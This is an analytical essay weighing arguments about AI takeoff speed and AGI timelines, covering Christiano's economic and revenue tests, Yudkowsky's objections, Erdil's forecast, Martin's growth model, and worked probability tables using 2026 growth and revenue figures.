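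One commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the paper, interpreted the tests similarly. Productivity isn't accelerating, and the trends in capital fit a singularity only if it is a century or more away. Based on this kind of economic evidence alone, the commenter would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, but would still give a meaningful probability to one arriving soon. That seems reasonable, because the data cover a fairly short period and a straight-line projection from them can't predict a change in the trend.

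The commenter added that periods of rapid acceleration usually follow other periods of acceleration, and that the economy had been relatively stagnant for about forty years. Allowing for this might push back the dates projected from the long history of economic growth by at least 20 to 40 years. This argument, too, holds only if AI's effects build up through the ordinary economy. If a laboratory could cross some threshold and then improve its AI very rapidly, the national accounts might look normal until it crossed that threshold.

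### Erdil's twenty years

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, expected much earlier dates than Nordhaus but later ones than most people in AI. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he gave a median of about twenty years until AI can do all remote work, and a 30% chance that this happens within ten years.

He first asks when the revenue of NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, would match the worldwide wages of people whose jobs can be done from home. About 60% of US output goes to labour, and such jobs account for 46% of US wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. Scaling this up to the world, and allowing for fewer such jobs in poorer countries, he estimates the total at about $20 trillion a year.

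If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would take seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annualised revenue had been rising by about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace it would take centuries, which Erdil thinks is far too pessimistic. He prefers a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

If revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year, even this modest slowdown makes the seventh take about eight and a half years and the whole process about 26. Erdil cites as a precedent the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s but grew about ten times more slowly after the dotcom boom.

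On its own, this extrapolation assumes a slow takeoff, because it treats AI's past revenue as a guide to how close full automation is. But unlike Nordhaus, Erdil also argues for that assumption. The main threat to it is a software-only singularity, in which AI automates AI research and improves itself very rapidly without needing many more chips. He gives several reasons to doubt this:

- Research jobs are messy, so automating them probably isn't much easier than automating remote work in general.
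- AI research needs computing power for experiments, and data from the real world, as well as clever ideas.
- Many improvements in software work only at large scale, so software progress may slow down if the supply of computing power does.

He also doubts that the first AI capable of all remote work will be cheap. He expects it to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. He estimates that in twenty years, $10 trillion a year could pay for about ten times the computing power of all human brains. At the end of 2024, NVIDIA's data-centre chips together matched only about four million brains. The AI industry earned roughly $10,000 a year for each top-end chip or its equivalent, about the same as world output per person. Revenue per chip had hardly changed since the release of ChatGPT, even though AI had become much more capable.

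These arguments matter more to his conclusion than the revenue curve does. Someone who accepts all his figures but expects a software-only singularity could still think AI will automate remote work in three years. Erdil says his objections to a software-only singularity aren't very strong, and that if they fail, such a singularity is about as likely as not. He gives a 10% chance that, within ten years, algorithmic progress speeds up tenfold for at least a few months while the supply of computing power at most doubles.

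He still expects explosive economic growth eventually, but only after AI has automated much of the economy. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median for US growth above 5% a year as about 2055 to 2060, a decade or more after his median for remote-work automation. The two forecasts come from separate discussions, so the exact gap may not mean much. But if fast growth comes after remote work is automated, its absence today isn't evidence that this automation is far off. He relies on AI revenue as the precursor instead.

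### Arguments that need a slow takeoff

Many other arguments against short timelines depend on the same assumption, often without stating it. In an online exchange in 2022, a sceptic disputed that the chance of transformative AI within ten years was more than 10%. He pointed out that Facebook was betting on virtual reality instead of AI, and that IBM had just sold its healthcare AI business after failing to meet enormous expectations. Microsoft was buying the games company Activision for $68 billion, 68 times what it had invested in OpenAI three years earlier.

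Another participant replied that these might just be evidence for a fast takeoff. If takeoff is slow, AI should bring large economic gains well before AGI, so disappointing products suggest that AGI is far away. But if takeoff is fast, a laboratory could build AGI while narrower systems were still failing in hospitals. Regulation might also limit revenue from those narrower systems without stopping the laboratory from building AGI.

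The sceptic agreed that his points were stronger if takeoff is slow, and defended that assumption. He said that sudden jumps in measures of technological progress are rare, that AI had mostly advanced one narrow field at a time, and that it was far from improving itself. He named OpenAI's programming model Codex and Google's use of AI in chip design as possible exceptions, and said he would change his mind if they proved to be significantly speeding up AI research. Later that year, he conceded that he had understated how much AI was contributing.

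His market evidence was also fragile for a reason unrelated to takeoff speed. Technology companies' purchases in a given year reflect what their executives believe about AI, and executives can change their minds much faster than the technology changes. In January 2023, Microsoft announced that it would invest billions more in OpenAI.

But one of the sceptic's arguments holds up fairly well even if takeoff is fast. He noted that AI had done best where training data was plentiful or easy to generate, such as in games a computer can play against itself for thousands of simulated years. Nobody can simulate founding a company or building a relationship in the same way. If AGI has to learn such things and the data doesn't exist, the shortage delays AGI itself, whether or not useful products come first.

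## Why a slow takeoff could also bring AGI sooner

Christiano expects AI to transform the world later than Kokotajlo does. Yet Christiano wrote in a 2018 essay that AI will have "a larger impact on the world, sooner" if takeoff is slow than if it is fast.

The sentence could mean that AI's effects come sooner relative to AGI, which is nearly true by definition, since a slow takeoff requires output to double before the most powerful systems arrive. It could also mean that AGI itself comes sooner, because useful early systems help people build it. This second claim needs an argument, and it seems to conflict with both inferences described so far. If slow takeoffs tend to bring AGI sooner, then learning that AGI is near should make someone more confident that takeoff will be slow, which is the opposite of what Kokotajlo concluded.

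### How early systems speed up later ones

The forum post *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* describes several ways early AI systems would help AGI arrive sooner. AI that can do part of a researcher's job speeds up AI research directly. Its profits attract money, talent and computing power. It also replaces workers in other industries, some of whom then go to work on AI. Each of these effects improves AI further, and better AI strengthens all of them. In a fast takeoff, AI isn't worth much until it crosses some threshold, so little of this help comes early enough to make much difference.

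In an online exchange, Christiano predicted mediocre coding assistants, then slightly better ones, until at some point AI made the whole field of AI research move twice as fast (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He thought the next doubling of speed might take only another six months, and the one after that three. These speedups refer to the output of the entire field after allowing for remaining bottlenecks, so a tool that halves the time it takes to write a paper doesn't count if everyone then waits for journal editors.

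He expected a similar escalation in spending. In 2021, he guessed that the world spent roughly $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on computer hardware research. He thought the total would probably reach trillions, mostly spent in the hope of future profits.

Yudkowsky doubted that early systems would earn or contribute nearly so much. He argued that regulators and slow-moving institutions already hold back most of the economy, so AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves very little. He also wouldn't be surprised if a laboratory built an extremely powerful prototype before anyone had used its predecessors to automate much research. These doubts are reasons to expect a fast takeoff, but they leave open whether a slow one would bring AGI sooner if it happened.

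A commenter on the forum post pointed out that a laboratory whose models improve very quickly has little reason to spend a year turning the current one into a product, because a better model will soon replace it. The laboratory has much more reason to do so if it expects to keep the same model for years. AI might therefore earn less when research is going faster. This weakens the argument from money, though investors can still pay in advance for profits they expect later. It weakens the argument from research less, because a laboratory can use its own models without selling them.

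Davidson's model also supports the direction of the effect. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* reports that timelines are shorter when the model includes the cognitive work that AI does before AGI.

### Holding the difficulty fixed

This reasoning suggests only that, for a given difficulty of building AGI, a slow takeoff would bring it sooner. It doesn't show how far away AGI is. The forum post's original title was "Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines", and its author added the condition about difficulty after a commenter called that version misleading. The post uses "gradual" to mean a takeoff that passes Christiano's test. The commenter pointed out that one person can expect an AI explosion next week and another can expect a gradual takeoff between 2150 and 2200 without either being inconsistent. These two people disagree about how hard AGI is to build.

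The post describes an imaginary graph of AI research speed over time. The area under the line until AGI arrives is the total progress that AGI requires. If that total is the same in both cases, the lower line takes longer to reach it.

Suppose AGI is 16 years away at the ordinary speed of research. If takeoff is sudden, research continues at that speed until AGI arrives, 16 years from now. If takeoff is gradual, and AI doubles the speed of research after the first six years, the remaining ten years of work take only five, so AGI arrives after 11 years.

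Even with the difficulty fixed, the comparison depends on what else we hold constant. The same commenter asked whether that should be the total research effort, the human research effort, or the way people decide how to allocate resources. If we fix the total effort, including work done by AI, useful early systems can't add anything and the gradual path loses its advantage. If we fix only the human effort, AI can still help with research, but it can't attract more researchers. The claim holds in full only if we fix the way people decide, which leaves them free to respond to useful AI by putting more resources into it. That seems the most natural comparison, because it is what people would actually do.

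### Martin's growth model

Sammy Martin put the argument into an equation in *Modelling Continuous Progress* (2020). He started from Bostrom's formula for the rate of improvement, effort divided by difficulty. Since roughly constant effort has so far produced roughly exponential progress, he assumed that improvement gets easier in proportion to the intelligence AI already has. Some of the effort comes from people and some from the AI itself:

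dI/dt = [c + f(I) × I] × I

f(I) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(I − A)))

Here, I is the AI's intelligence, c is the effort from people, and A is the level of intelligence that counts as AGI. The function f is the fraction of its intelligence that the AI can usefully apply to improving itself. It rises from near zero to one, and passes one half at A. d sets how abruptly f rises. If d is infinite, the AI applies none of its intelligence to improving itself until it reaches A, and then applies all of it. If d is small, it applies a little from early on.

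Martin set A to 4 and compared a gradual case, where d is 0.5, with a sudden jump. AGI arrived at about t = 1.5 in the gradual case and after t = 2 in the sudden case, in arbitrary units of time.

Setting the starting intelligence to 0.5 and c to 1 reproduces both dates. With a jump, intelligence has to grow eightfold through human effort alone, which takes ln 8, or about 2.08, units of time. In the gradual case, the equation gives about 1.49. By the time intelligence reaches 2, half the AGI level, the AI already contributes about half as much effort as people do.

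After AGI, the sudden case grows faster at any given level of intelligence, because the AI can immediately apply all of its intelligence to improving itself. But it still doesn't catch up. With the same values, intelligence becomes infinite at about t = 2.3 in the sudden case and before t = 1.9 in the gradual one.

Nothing real becomes infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a later paper on differential-equation models of self-improvement, argues that the time each round of improvement physically takes is crucial. Once developers can't shorten the rounds any further, growth should stop accelerating as sharply. This is mainly a problem for what Martin's model predicts after AGI, when the rounds would have to be extremely short, but the difference between his two arrival dates comes from the period before AGI.

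A more serious limitation is that the model's assumptions guarantee its result. At every level of intelligence below A, the gradual case includes a contribution from AI that the sudden case leaves out, so the gradual case reaches A first whatever numbers we choose. The model shows that the argument is coherent and lets us estimate the size of the effect under particular assumptions, but it isn't independent evidence that early AI will be useful for research.

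The result also depends on both cases having the same A. If someone expects a jump because they think AGI needs an intelligence of only about 2.2, AGI also arrives at t = 1.49 in the sudden case. A disagreement of less than a factor of two about the intelligence AGI needs can therefore cancel the whole effect.

Gradual self-improvement doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff on Christiano's test, either. To produce a slow takeoff, Martin also had to make self-improvement fairly powerful by multiplying the AI's contribution by five. He then rescaled time so that an ordinary doubling took 23 years, about as long as the world economy takes now. One gradual case produced doublings of nine years, four years, and then about one year. The sudden case went straight from two 23-year doublings to a one-year doubling. Martin called it "irresponsible" to apply this to the real economy, since the model describes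 intelligence and doesn't include an economy.

His gradual curves are still very steep. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerous to ski down.

### Where the finish line is

Yudkowsky called it disingenuous for Christiano to say that AI would have a larger impact sooner under slow takeoff. He argued that people who believed in slow takeoff usually expected AI's large effects later than he did, counting from 2021. The effects they expected were "earlier" only relative to the date when superintelligence becomes reachable, and that date depends on how one thinks intelligence grows as AI systems get bigger. On the graph he considered correct, the slow curve starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks, and peaks later.

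He was right about what people expected. Later in the same exchange, he asked whether Christiano's prediction would change if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano answered that he would have been wrong if this happened in 2025, at least if it meant something like an enormous structure built around the sun to capture its energy, and not just that things felt crazy. He said some important assumptions behind his prediction would then have failed. So although Christiano thought slow takeoff meant AGI would come "sooner", he would have treated a very early arrival as evidence against his view.

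These positions are compatible. The claim about fixed difficulty compares slow and fast takeoffs assuming AGI is equally hard to build in both, and Yudkowsky's objection doesn't affect that comparison. But people who disagree about takeoff speed usually also disagree about how hard AGI is to build, so we can't use the claim to determine which of them should expect AGI first.

The philosopher Stefan Schubert proposed a counterexample to the claim. If a fast takeoff gave us AGI tomorrow, a gradual takeoff would surely mean longer timelines, because it couldn't be over by then. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that Schubert was comparing two different levels of difficulty, since AGI could arrive tomorrow only if people already knew enough to build it, and takeoff would be gradual partly because they didn't.

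This reply works, but it makes the claim much less useful, because if such replies are allowed, no example could count against it. If AGI is one day's work away, a gradual takeoff can't happen at all, so it can't be earlier or later than a sudden one. At the other extreme, Schubert noted that if every improvement in AI is hard, gradual takeoff and long timelines go together. The response was that a sudden takeoff could never happen in such a world, so a gradual one would still come sooner.

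Another commenter suggested treating the comparison as undefined when only one kind of takeoff is possible. This seems sensible, and it leaves a middle range of difficulties where the claim is meaningful. But a forecaster asking whether AGI could arrive next year cares most about the cases this rule excludes.

Another suggestion was to say that, for any level of difficulty, faster growth before takeoff means shorter timelines. Schubert agreed, but thought this was almost trivial. He suspected that the original claim sounded deeper than it was because people switched between an obviously true version and a more interesting one that might be false.

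### Two starting assumptions

Even with the difficulty fixed, the answer can depend on which point the two paths share before we account for any acceleration. One commenter, who accepted that useful early AI would attract money and speed up research, showed this with two examples. In both, we'll suppose the shared date is 20 years away.

Suppose AGI would take 20 years on either path without any acceleration. On the gradual path, useful systems appear earlier and speed up the remaining work, so AGI arrives after perhaps ten years, compared with 20 on the sudden path.

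Assume instead that both paths get *halfway* to AGI in 20 years. The sudden path then jumps the rest of the way immediately, while the gradual path needs ten more years and would get there in 30. The commenter estimated that if early systems brought the gradual path's halfway point forward to ten years from now, AGI would arrive after 25 years, still later than on the sudden path.

Those last figures are inconsistent. If the gradual path reaches halfway after ten years, and the second half takes no more than the original ten, AGI arrives within 20 years, no later than on the sudden path. But the commenter's result is possible with a weaker acceleration. If early systems shorten the first half from 20 years to 18 and the second half from ten years to seven, the gradual path takes 25 years and the sudden path still takes 20.

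The outcome therefore depends on whether early AI saves more time than a jump would skip. The better starting assumption depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone with independent evidence about when AGI will arrive might reasonably start with the first. But most of our evidence is about what AI can do now and how quickly it has been improving, which makes the second more natural. One could object that if a path skips half the work, AGI must have been easier all along, so its difficulty wasn't fixed. But by that standard, we can't tell how difficult AGI is until we know how takeoff will go.

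Another objection is that a gradual takeoff won't bring AGI sooner if developers on the sudden path already have as much investment as they can use effectively. More money wouldn't help in that case, but AI could still help with the research. Christiano imagined investment rising until the main constraint was a shortage of skilled labour, which would make AI that could do skilled work extremely valuable. The objection is stronger if the main constraint is something AI can't quickly supply, such as chip factories or the time it takes to run experiments.

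### Causes and evidence

Shlegeris thinks the missing precursors outweigh Christiano's reasons. He reconciled the two arguments by saying that slow takeoffs *cause* shorter timelines but are *evidence for* longer ones.

This is not a paradox. Antibiotics shorten infections, but people taking them may well stay ill longer than people who aren't, because doctors prescribe them for more serious infections. With takeoff, the difficulty of building AGI corresponds to the seriousness of the infection.

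Martin's model includes only the causal effect. In a reply to Shlegeris, Martin said he had been comparing different ways the world could be, with the AGI threshold fixed in advance. Shlegeris was comparing what different forecasters should believe when nobody knows where the threshold is. Martin thought Shlegeris was right that the evidence outweighed the causal effect, but wasn't sure there was a rigorous way to compare them.

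The two claims are useful to different people. A government that wants to know whether restricting useful AI tools would delay AGI should look at the causal claim. A forecaster who has just become convinced that takeoff will be slow should consider both when estimating when AGI will arrive.

Expecting a sudden takeoff can also be a reason to expect AGI later. In the discussion of *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, one participant guessed that Yudkowsky mostly expected a paradigm shift that would rapidly unlock general intelligence. Another replied that Yudkowsky should then have longer timelines, because paradigm shifts take quite a while.

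### A worked illustration

A simple model can show how the two effects combine. The numbers are invented and aren't a forecast.

Let K be the distance to AGI, measured in years of progress at the ordinary speed. Suppose we know only that K is between 0 and 20, with every value equally likely. If takeoff is sudden, AGI arrives after K years and nothing unusual happens beforehand. If takeoff is gradual, AI has visible effects over the last ten years' worth of progress, and research goes twice as fast during that stretch, so it lasts five years. In the earlier example, K was 16, so AGI arrived after 11 years on the gradual path and 16 on the sudden one.

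The gradual path is faster for every value of K above zero. It saves five years if K is above ten and halves the time if K is below ten.

If no effects are visible yet, K must be at least ten on the gradual path, because otherwise the effects would have begun. We learn nothing about K on the sudden path.

| | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary years of progress left (K) | 0–20, average 10 | 10–20, average 15 |
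| Years until AGI | 0–20, average 10 | 5–15, average 10 |
| Chance of AGI within 5 years | 25% | 0% |
| Chance of AGI within 8 years | 40% | 30% |
| Chance of AGI in 5 to 15 years | 50% | 100% |

The average time until AGI is ten years whether takeoff is gradual or sudden. On the gradual path, seeing no effects adds five years to the average, and faster research takes five years off. But the range of possible dates is very different. A forecaster who expects a gradual takeoff can rule out AGI within five years, while one who expects a sudden takeoff should give it a 25% chance.

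We can also use the model to estimate how likely each kind of takeoff is. Suppose we initially think sudden and gradual takeoffs are equally likely. We are certain to see no effects at this stage if takeoff is sudden, but have only a 50% chance of seeing none if it is gradual. Seeing no effects therefore makes a sudden takeoff twice as likely as a gradual one, or about 67% likely, before we learn anything about timelines.

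If we then learn that AGI will arrive within eight years, the odds become 2 × 40% to 1 × 30%, and the probability of a sudden takeoff rises to about 73%. The date changes the probability modestly, and most of the rise from 50% came from the missing effects. If we instead learn that AGI will arrive in five to 15 years, the odds become 2 × 50% to 1 × 100%, and the probability returns to 50%. A fairly early date can therefore be evidence for a gradual takeoff, as long as it leaves time for one.

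These results depend heavily on how much AI speeds up research. The next table varies only the speed-up and keeps the assumption that no effects are visible yet.

| Speed-up over the last ten units | Length of visible effects | Years until AGI if gradual | Probability of a sudden takeoff, given AGI within 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 8 years | 8–18, average 13 | 100% |
| 2 times | 5 years | 5–15, average 10 | 73% |
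| 4 times | 2.5 years | 2.5–12.5, average 7.5 | 59% |

If research speeds up only a little, the evidence from missing effects outweighs the causal effect, and AGI arrives three years later on average under a gradual takeoff than under a sudden one. If research speeds up a lot, the causal effect is stronger, and AGI arrives two and a half years sooner on average under a gradual takeoff. In that case, learning that AGI is less than eight years away lowers the probability of a sudden takeoff from 67% to 59%. The two effects balance at twice the ordinary research speed only because of the numbers chosen here. If a gradual takeoff is also a sign that AGI is harder to build, so that K could be as high as 30 on the gradual path, the average for that path rises back to 15 years even when research doubles in speed.

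In the case with a fourfold speed-up, the effects are visible for only two and a half years, which is a short time to fit the four-year doubling in Christiano's version of slow takeoff. The reversal can also happen in a longer takeoff. Suppose the effects begin 16 units before AGI instead of ten, and research again goes four times as fast. The effects then last four years, and if we haven't seen any yet, a gradual takeoff would bring AGI four to eight years from now. The absence of effects alone makes the probability of a sudden takeoff 83%, because there were so many chances to see them. Learning that AGI will arrive within eight years lowers it to 67%, but learning that it will arrive within four years raises it to 100%.

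## Whether a slow takeoff has already begun

The arguments in both directions rely on two premises, that a slow takeoff would have visible early effects and that nobody has seen them yet. Kokotajlo could state the second premise in 2021 and expect little disagreement. By late 2026, whether it holds depends on what one measures. The world economy is growing at about its usual rate, but the revenue of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, more than tripled between the first and third quarters of the year.

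### Growth is still ordinary

In October 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, compared with 3.5% in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). To double in four years, the economy would have to grow by 19% a year, about six times the 2026 forecast. Even doubling in eight years would require 9% a year. World output is roughly $100 trillion, so growing by 19% instead of 3% would add about $16 trillion more output in a single year.

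US growth looks only slightly stronger. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis release *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate assumes that the quarter's pace lasts all year. Output grew by 1.1% in the quarter itself, while doubling in four years would require growth of 4.4% every quarter. For 2026 as a whole, the IMF expected US growth of 2.3%.

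The 4.3% figure may also change, as the first estimate of 3.4% did. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) traces much of the revision to software investment, and mainly to new figures for software prices. If software turns out to be cheaper than statisticians thought, the same spending counts as more output. A large part of what AI adds will be software, so its measured contribution to growth will depend partly on how statisticians price software.

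AI is also already affecting growth through investment. The IMF thought that strong AI investment was offsetting the energy shock from the war in the Middle East, and it raised its forecasts for several countries that supply AI hardware, including South Korea and Malaysia. But building a data centre counts as output whether or not its AI turns out to be useful. Christiano expected trillions of dollars of investment before explosive growth, so the current spending fits his view. It could also be an ordinary investment boom that ends badly, and the IMF's chief economist named a reassessment of AI's profitability as one of the main risks to growth.

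Judging by output, a slow takeoff has not begun. How much this tells us depends on how large AI's contribution to output should be by now, and in many slow takeoffs it would still be too small to notice.

Suppose the leading AI companies together earn $135 billion a year, about 0.14% of world output (the source of this figure is explained two headings below). Suppose also that this revenue is AI's whole contribution to output, that it triples every year, and that the rest of world output stays constant at $100 trillion. This is roughly the boundary case in Christiano's simple model, where takeoff only just counts as slow.

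| Years from now | AI revenue | World growth during the year due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.4 trillion | 0.3% |
| 2 | $1.2 trillion | 0.8% |
| 3 | $3.6 trillion | 2.4% |
| 4 | $11 trillion | 7% |
| 5 | $33 trillion | 20% |
| 6 | $98 trillion | 49% |
| 7 | $295 trillion | 99% |

For the first two years, AI's contribution is about the size of an ordinary revision to economic statistics, but by the seventh year it doubles the world economy. Revenue is a crude measure of that contribution, since customers may gain far more than they pay, or may only be moving money from one supplier to another. But an error of a factor of three would shift the table by only one year.

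Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore poor evidence against a slow takeoff that ends in 2033. It is much better evidence against one that ends in 2030, because growth would have to accelerate almost immediately. The 2030 case is the one that matters for the argument from short timelines, and in that case the growth figures support the argument's premise.

### Two readings of the same world

In a recent forum exchange, eight years after Christiano proposed his test, one participant applied it literally. The participant argued that the world economy had not gone through any of the test's doublings and that AI had had no discernible effect on world output. Takeoff in this sense therefore hadn't started, and there had been little chance to see whether it would be slow.

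Another participant thought takeoff had begun, but under conditions that people in the old debate didn't foresee. They pictured takeoff as the time between AGI and superintelligence. Developers have instead built programs that fall short of AGI but can do things most people once assumed only AGI could do. These programs are better than most humans in some areas, worse in others, and already make programmers and mathematicians more productive.

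The first participant replied that the conditions weren't so different from those Christiano had described. Christiano had predicted that incredibly powerful AI would arrive in a world that merely very powerful AI had already turned upside down. The world plainly hadn't reached that state. Anyone who thinks takeoff is under way, or who expects AGI within a year or two, should therefore expect the kind of takeoff that Christiano would call fast. (The participant personally expected neither.)

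That seems right as a reading of Christiano, but the second participant has a point about capabilities. If takeoff began in 2023, when AI systems first became useful for a wide range of intellectual work, and ends in 2029, it lasts six years. Many people would call that slow, even though only three years remain. So someone who dates takeoff from early capabilities can consistently expect both AGI soon and a takeoff that lasts several years. They still can't expect the economic build-up that Christiano's test requires, unless growth rises sharply and very soon.

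The same discussion covered Yudkowsky's admission that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. The admission concerns the pace of progress up to roughly human level. He made clear that it didn't extend to the vast range of ability he believes lies above Einstein, so it doesn't change what he expects to happen after AGI.

In an earlier discussion, another commenter similarly said that the smoothness of progress so far was mildly surprising, but that an abrupt speedup was only ever expected once AI could do AI research and improve itself. This commenter would have bet at two-to-one odds that Christiano's prediction of a four-year doubling would fail, because developers were scaling up AI much faster than AI was producing economic value.

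The other person in that exchange doubted that there was any such threshold. They found it hard to imagine that going from automating 99.99% of someone's work to automating 100% would suddenly change everything, and guessed that AI was already closer to automating 20% of their own work than 1%. If so, progress towards automated research is gradual and started some time ago. But one researcher's impression of their own work is weak evidence, and a laboratory could automate most of its research without any visible effect on the growth figures.

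### Christiano's revenue test

In 2023, Christiano proposed looking for early signs in the revenue of general-purpose AI systems instead of in world output. He reasoned that, on either view, AI has a large effect on world output only fairly close to explosive growth, and that revenue should respond much earlier.

On Christiano's view of slow takeoff, AI revenue should reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, and automating the whole economy should look like a continuation of that trend. On the fast view, AI earns less than that before takeoff, but it is unclear how much less. Christiano set the range at $10 million to $10 trillion a year. At the low end, ten people in a basement build AGI before anyone has sold many AI products. The high end falls just short of a slow takeoff.

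He then assumed that if takeoff is fast, AI's revenue is equally likely to top out in any of the six factors of ten in this range. That gives a one-in-six chance that it tops out between $10 million and $100 million, the same chance for $100 million to $1 billion, and so on. If takeoff is slow, revenue is certain to pass through the whole range.

When revenue reaches $1 billion, two of the six steps are behind us. A slow takeoff was certain to get this far, while a fast one had only a four-in-six chance, so the observation favours slow takeoff by a factor of 1 ÷ (4/6), or 3/2. At $100 billion, only two steps remain and the factor is 3. In general, for annual revenue R in dollars,

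factor in favour of slow takeoff = 6 / (13 − log₁₀ R)

At $1 trillion it would be 6. At $10 trillion the formula divides by zero, so a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition is no longer possible.

In 2023, he guessed that revenue from these systems was around $1 billion a year and would reach $10 billion within two or three years, if not sooner. Revenue has since grown far beyond that, with Anthropic alone reporting a run rate of $81 billion in a filing described by Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. The figure is unaudited, and because a run rate projects recent revenue over a full year, it can mislead when sales are changing quickly. Ehsan notes that the figure followed a one-month surge and that the filing warns of a possible sharp slowdown.

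The company's quarterly revenue supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's prospectus shows revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) splits this into $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, and cites media reports of $16.8 billion in the third. At the third-quarter rate, annual revenue would be about $67 billion, so a run rate of $81 billion a few weeks later is plausible.

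OpenAI's revenue is harder to determine because press reports of its run rate this autumn rely on unnamed sources, but the exact figure has little effect on the test's result.

| Assumed OpenAI run rate | Total with Anthropic's $81 billion | Factor in favour of slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $81 billion | 2.9 |
| $19 billion | $100 billion | 3.0 |
| $54 billion | $135 billion | 3.2 |
| $119 billion | $200 billion | 3.5 |

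A factor of 3.2 would raise a 50% probability of slow takeoff to 76%, or a 30% probability to 58%. But anyone who had already adjusted for the first $1 billion in 2023 should apply only the remaining factor of 2.1, which raises 50% to 68%.

The range matters more than the revenue figures. Christiano acknowledged that, under his usual definition of slow takeoff, AI could earn considerably more than $10 trillion before fast takeoff is strictly ruled out, and he offered to raise the upper end to $100 trillion. With that change, there are seven steps instead of six, and $135 billion gives a factor of 2.4. He also thought the cost of running AI might be a better measure than its revenue, because revenue depends on accounting details such as whether a company sells its AI or uses it internally.

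These numbers are compatible with the growth figures but use a different scale. $135 billion is more than two-thirds of the way from $10 million to $10 trillion in factors of ten, but only a little over 1% of the way in dollars. The revenue test is about which kind of takeoff to expect, and it gives equal weight to each factor of ten. It doesn't imply that most of a slow takeoff has already happened.

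Anthropic's revenue rose by about 45% from the second quarter to the third, much less than in the previous quarter. Even this slower pace would multiply revenue by 4.4 if it lasted a year, which is past the threefold boundary in Christiano's simple model. So although high revenue favours a slow takeoff on his 2023 test, continued growth at this pace would count as a fast one on his 2018 test.

Anthropic's sales are only part of the industry's, and some of its growth may have come at the expense of rivals. Christiano would also expect bottlenecks to slow growth as AI becomes a larger part of the economy. Understanding AI raises the possibility that growth will slow sooner, because demand for Anthropic's products is approaching saturation. Revenue could then level off long before it reaches the trillions, in which case the growth so far would not have been the start of a slow takeoff.

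Revenue is also still far from Christiano's prediction. Starting from $135 billion, it would reach $10 trillion in about six years if it doubled every year, four if it tripled, and three at Anthropic's third-quarter pace. None of these is fast enough for someone who expects explosive growth in 2028. The revenue test can give them more reason to believe in slow takeoff in general, but it doesn't make slow takeoff fit their own timeline.

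### Whether fast takeoff predicts anything about revenue

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected to the test as soon as Christiano proposed it. He expected a fast takeoff, by which he meant less than two years between when people widely understand how AGI could work and when AI transforms everything. He didn't regard large language models as early versions of AGI, because he thought AGI would need something importantly different that nobody had built even in primitive form.

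In Byrnes's view, language models earn revenue as useful software, and a belief in fast takeoff implies nothing about how much. He compared the belief to the law of conservation of energy, which can't be used to predict how quickly tritium decays. It would be silly to treat the law as giving equal probability to every half-life from a tiny fraction of a second to the age of the universe, and then to count the measured value as evidence against it. To estimate AI revenue, Byrnes would look at what the systems can do and how large the relevant markets are.

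Christiano replied that anyone who predicts a fast takeoff is also predicting that weaker AI systems will not transform the world before AGI does. If they did, takeoff would have been slow, and AGI would no longer be the event that matters most. Some amount of revenue from these systems must therefore count against the prediction, even if the person making it hasn't decided how much.

He conceded that all the evidence might come at the end. Someone who is sure that revenue from systems short of AGI will level off between $1 trillion and $10 trillion would learn nothing from seeing it reach $1 billion or $100 billion. But he asked what principle would let these systems earn $1 trillion and stop them from earning $10 trillion.

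Byrnes suggested that AI systems short of AGI might become about as important as the internet, cars or the printing press, and then plateau. He also argued that the early part of Christiano's range had never been in doubt, because the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year and tourists were using poor machine translation in the 1990s. Nobody sensible would have predicted that AI short of AGI could never earn $1 billion. A theory that predicts both a $1 billion industry and a $100 trillion one shouldn't get much credit when only the first has come true.

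Christiano's own estimates support this part of the objection. In the same discussion, he said that the technology of 2023 could easily earn $10 billion to $100 billion a year with no further progress. If so, even someone who thought progress was about to stop should have expected revenue to get most of the way to its current level. Starting the range at $1 billion, as Byrnes's argument suggests, cuts the factor at $135 billion from 3.2 to 2.1. Starting it at $100 billion cuts the factor to 1.07, which is almost no evidence.

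Christiano answered that it hadn't been obvious in advance that a system trained to imitate human writing could handle customer support or help software engineers. He cared about revenue because it summarises how much of this work AI can do. Byrnes agreed that anyone surprised by what language models could do should change their mind, but thought the revenue figure gave them no further reason to.

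Both have a point, because the strength of the test depends on which version of fast takeoff is being tested. Revenue of $135 billion is strong evidence against a scenario in which ten people build AGI in a basement while the rest of the AI industry earns almost nothing. It is very weak evidence against the view of Byrnes, who expects useful language models, then a plateau, then a different kind of AI. Revenue in the trillions would be substantial evidence against his view too.

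Christiano accepted that people could also expect a fast takeoff because they expect short timelines, without making predictions about existing systems. He said that if someone's median estimate for brain-like AGI was under ten years away, he would disagree with them mostly about the timeline.

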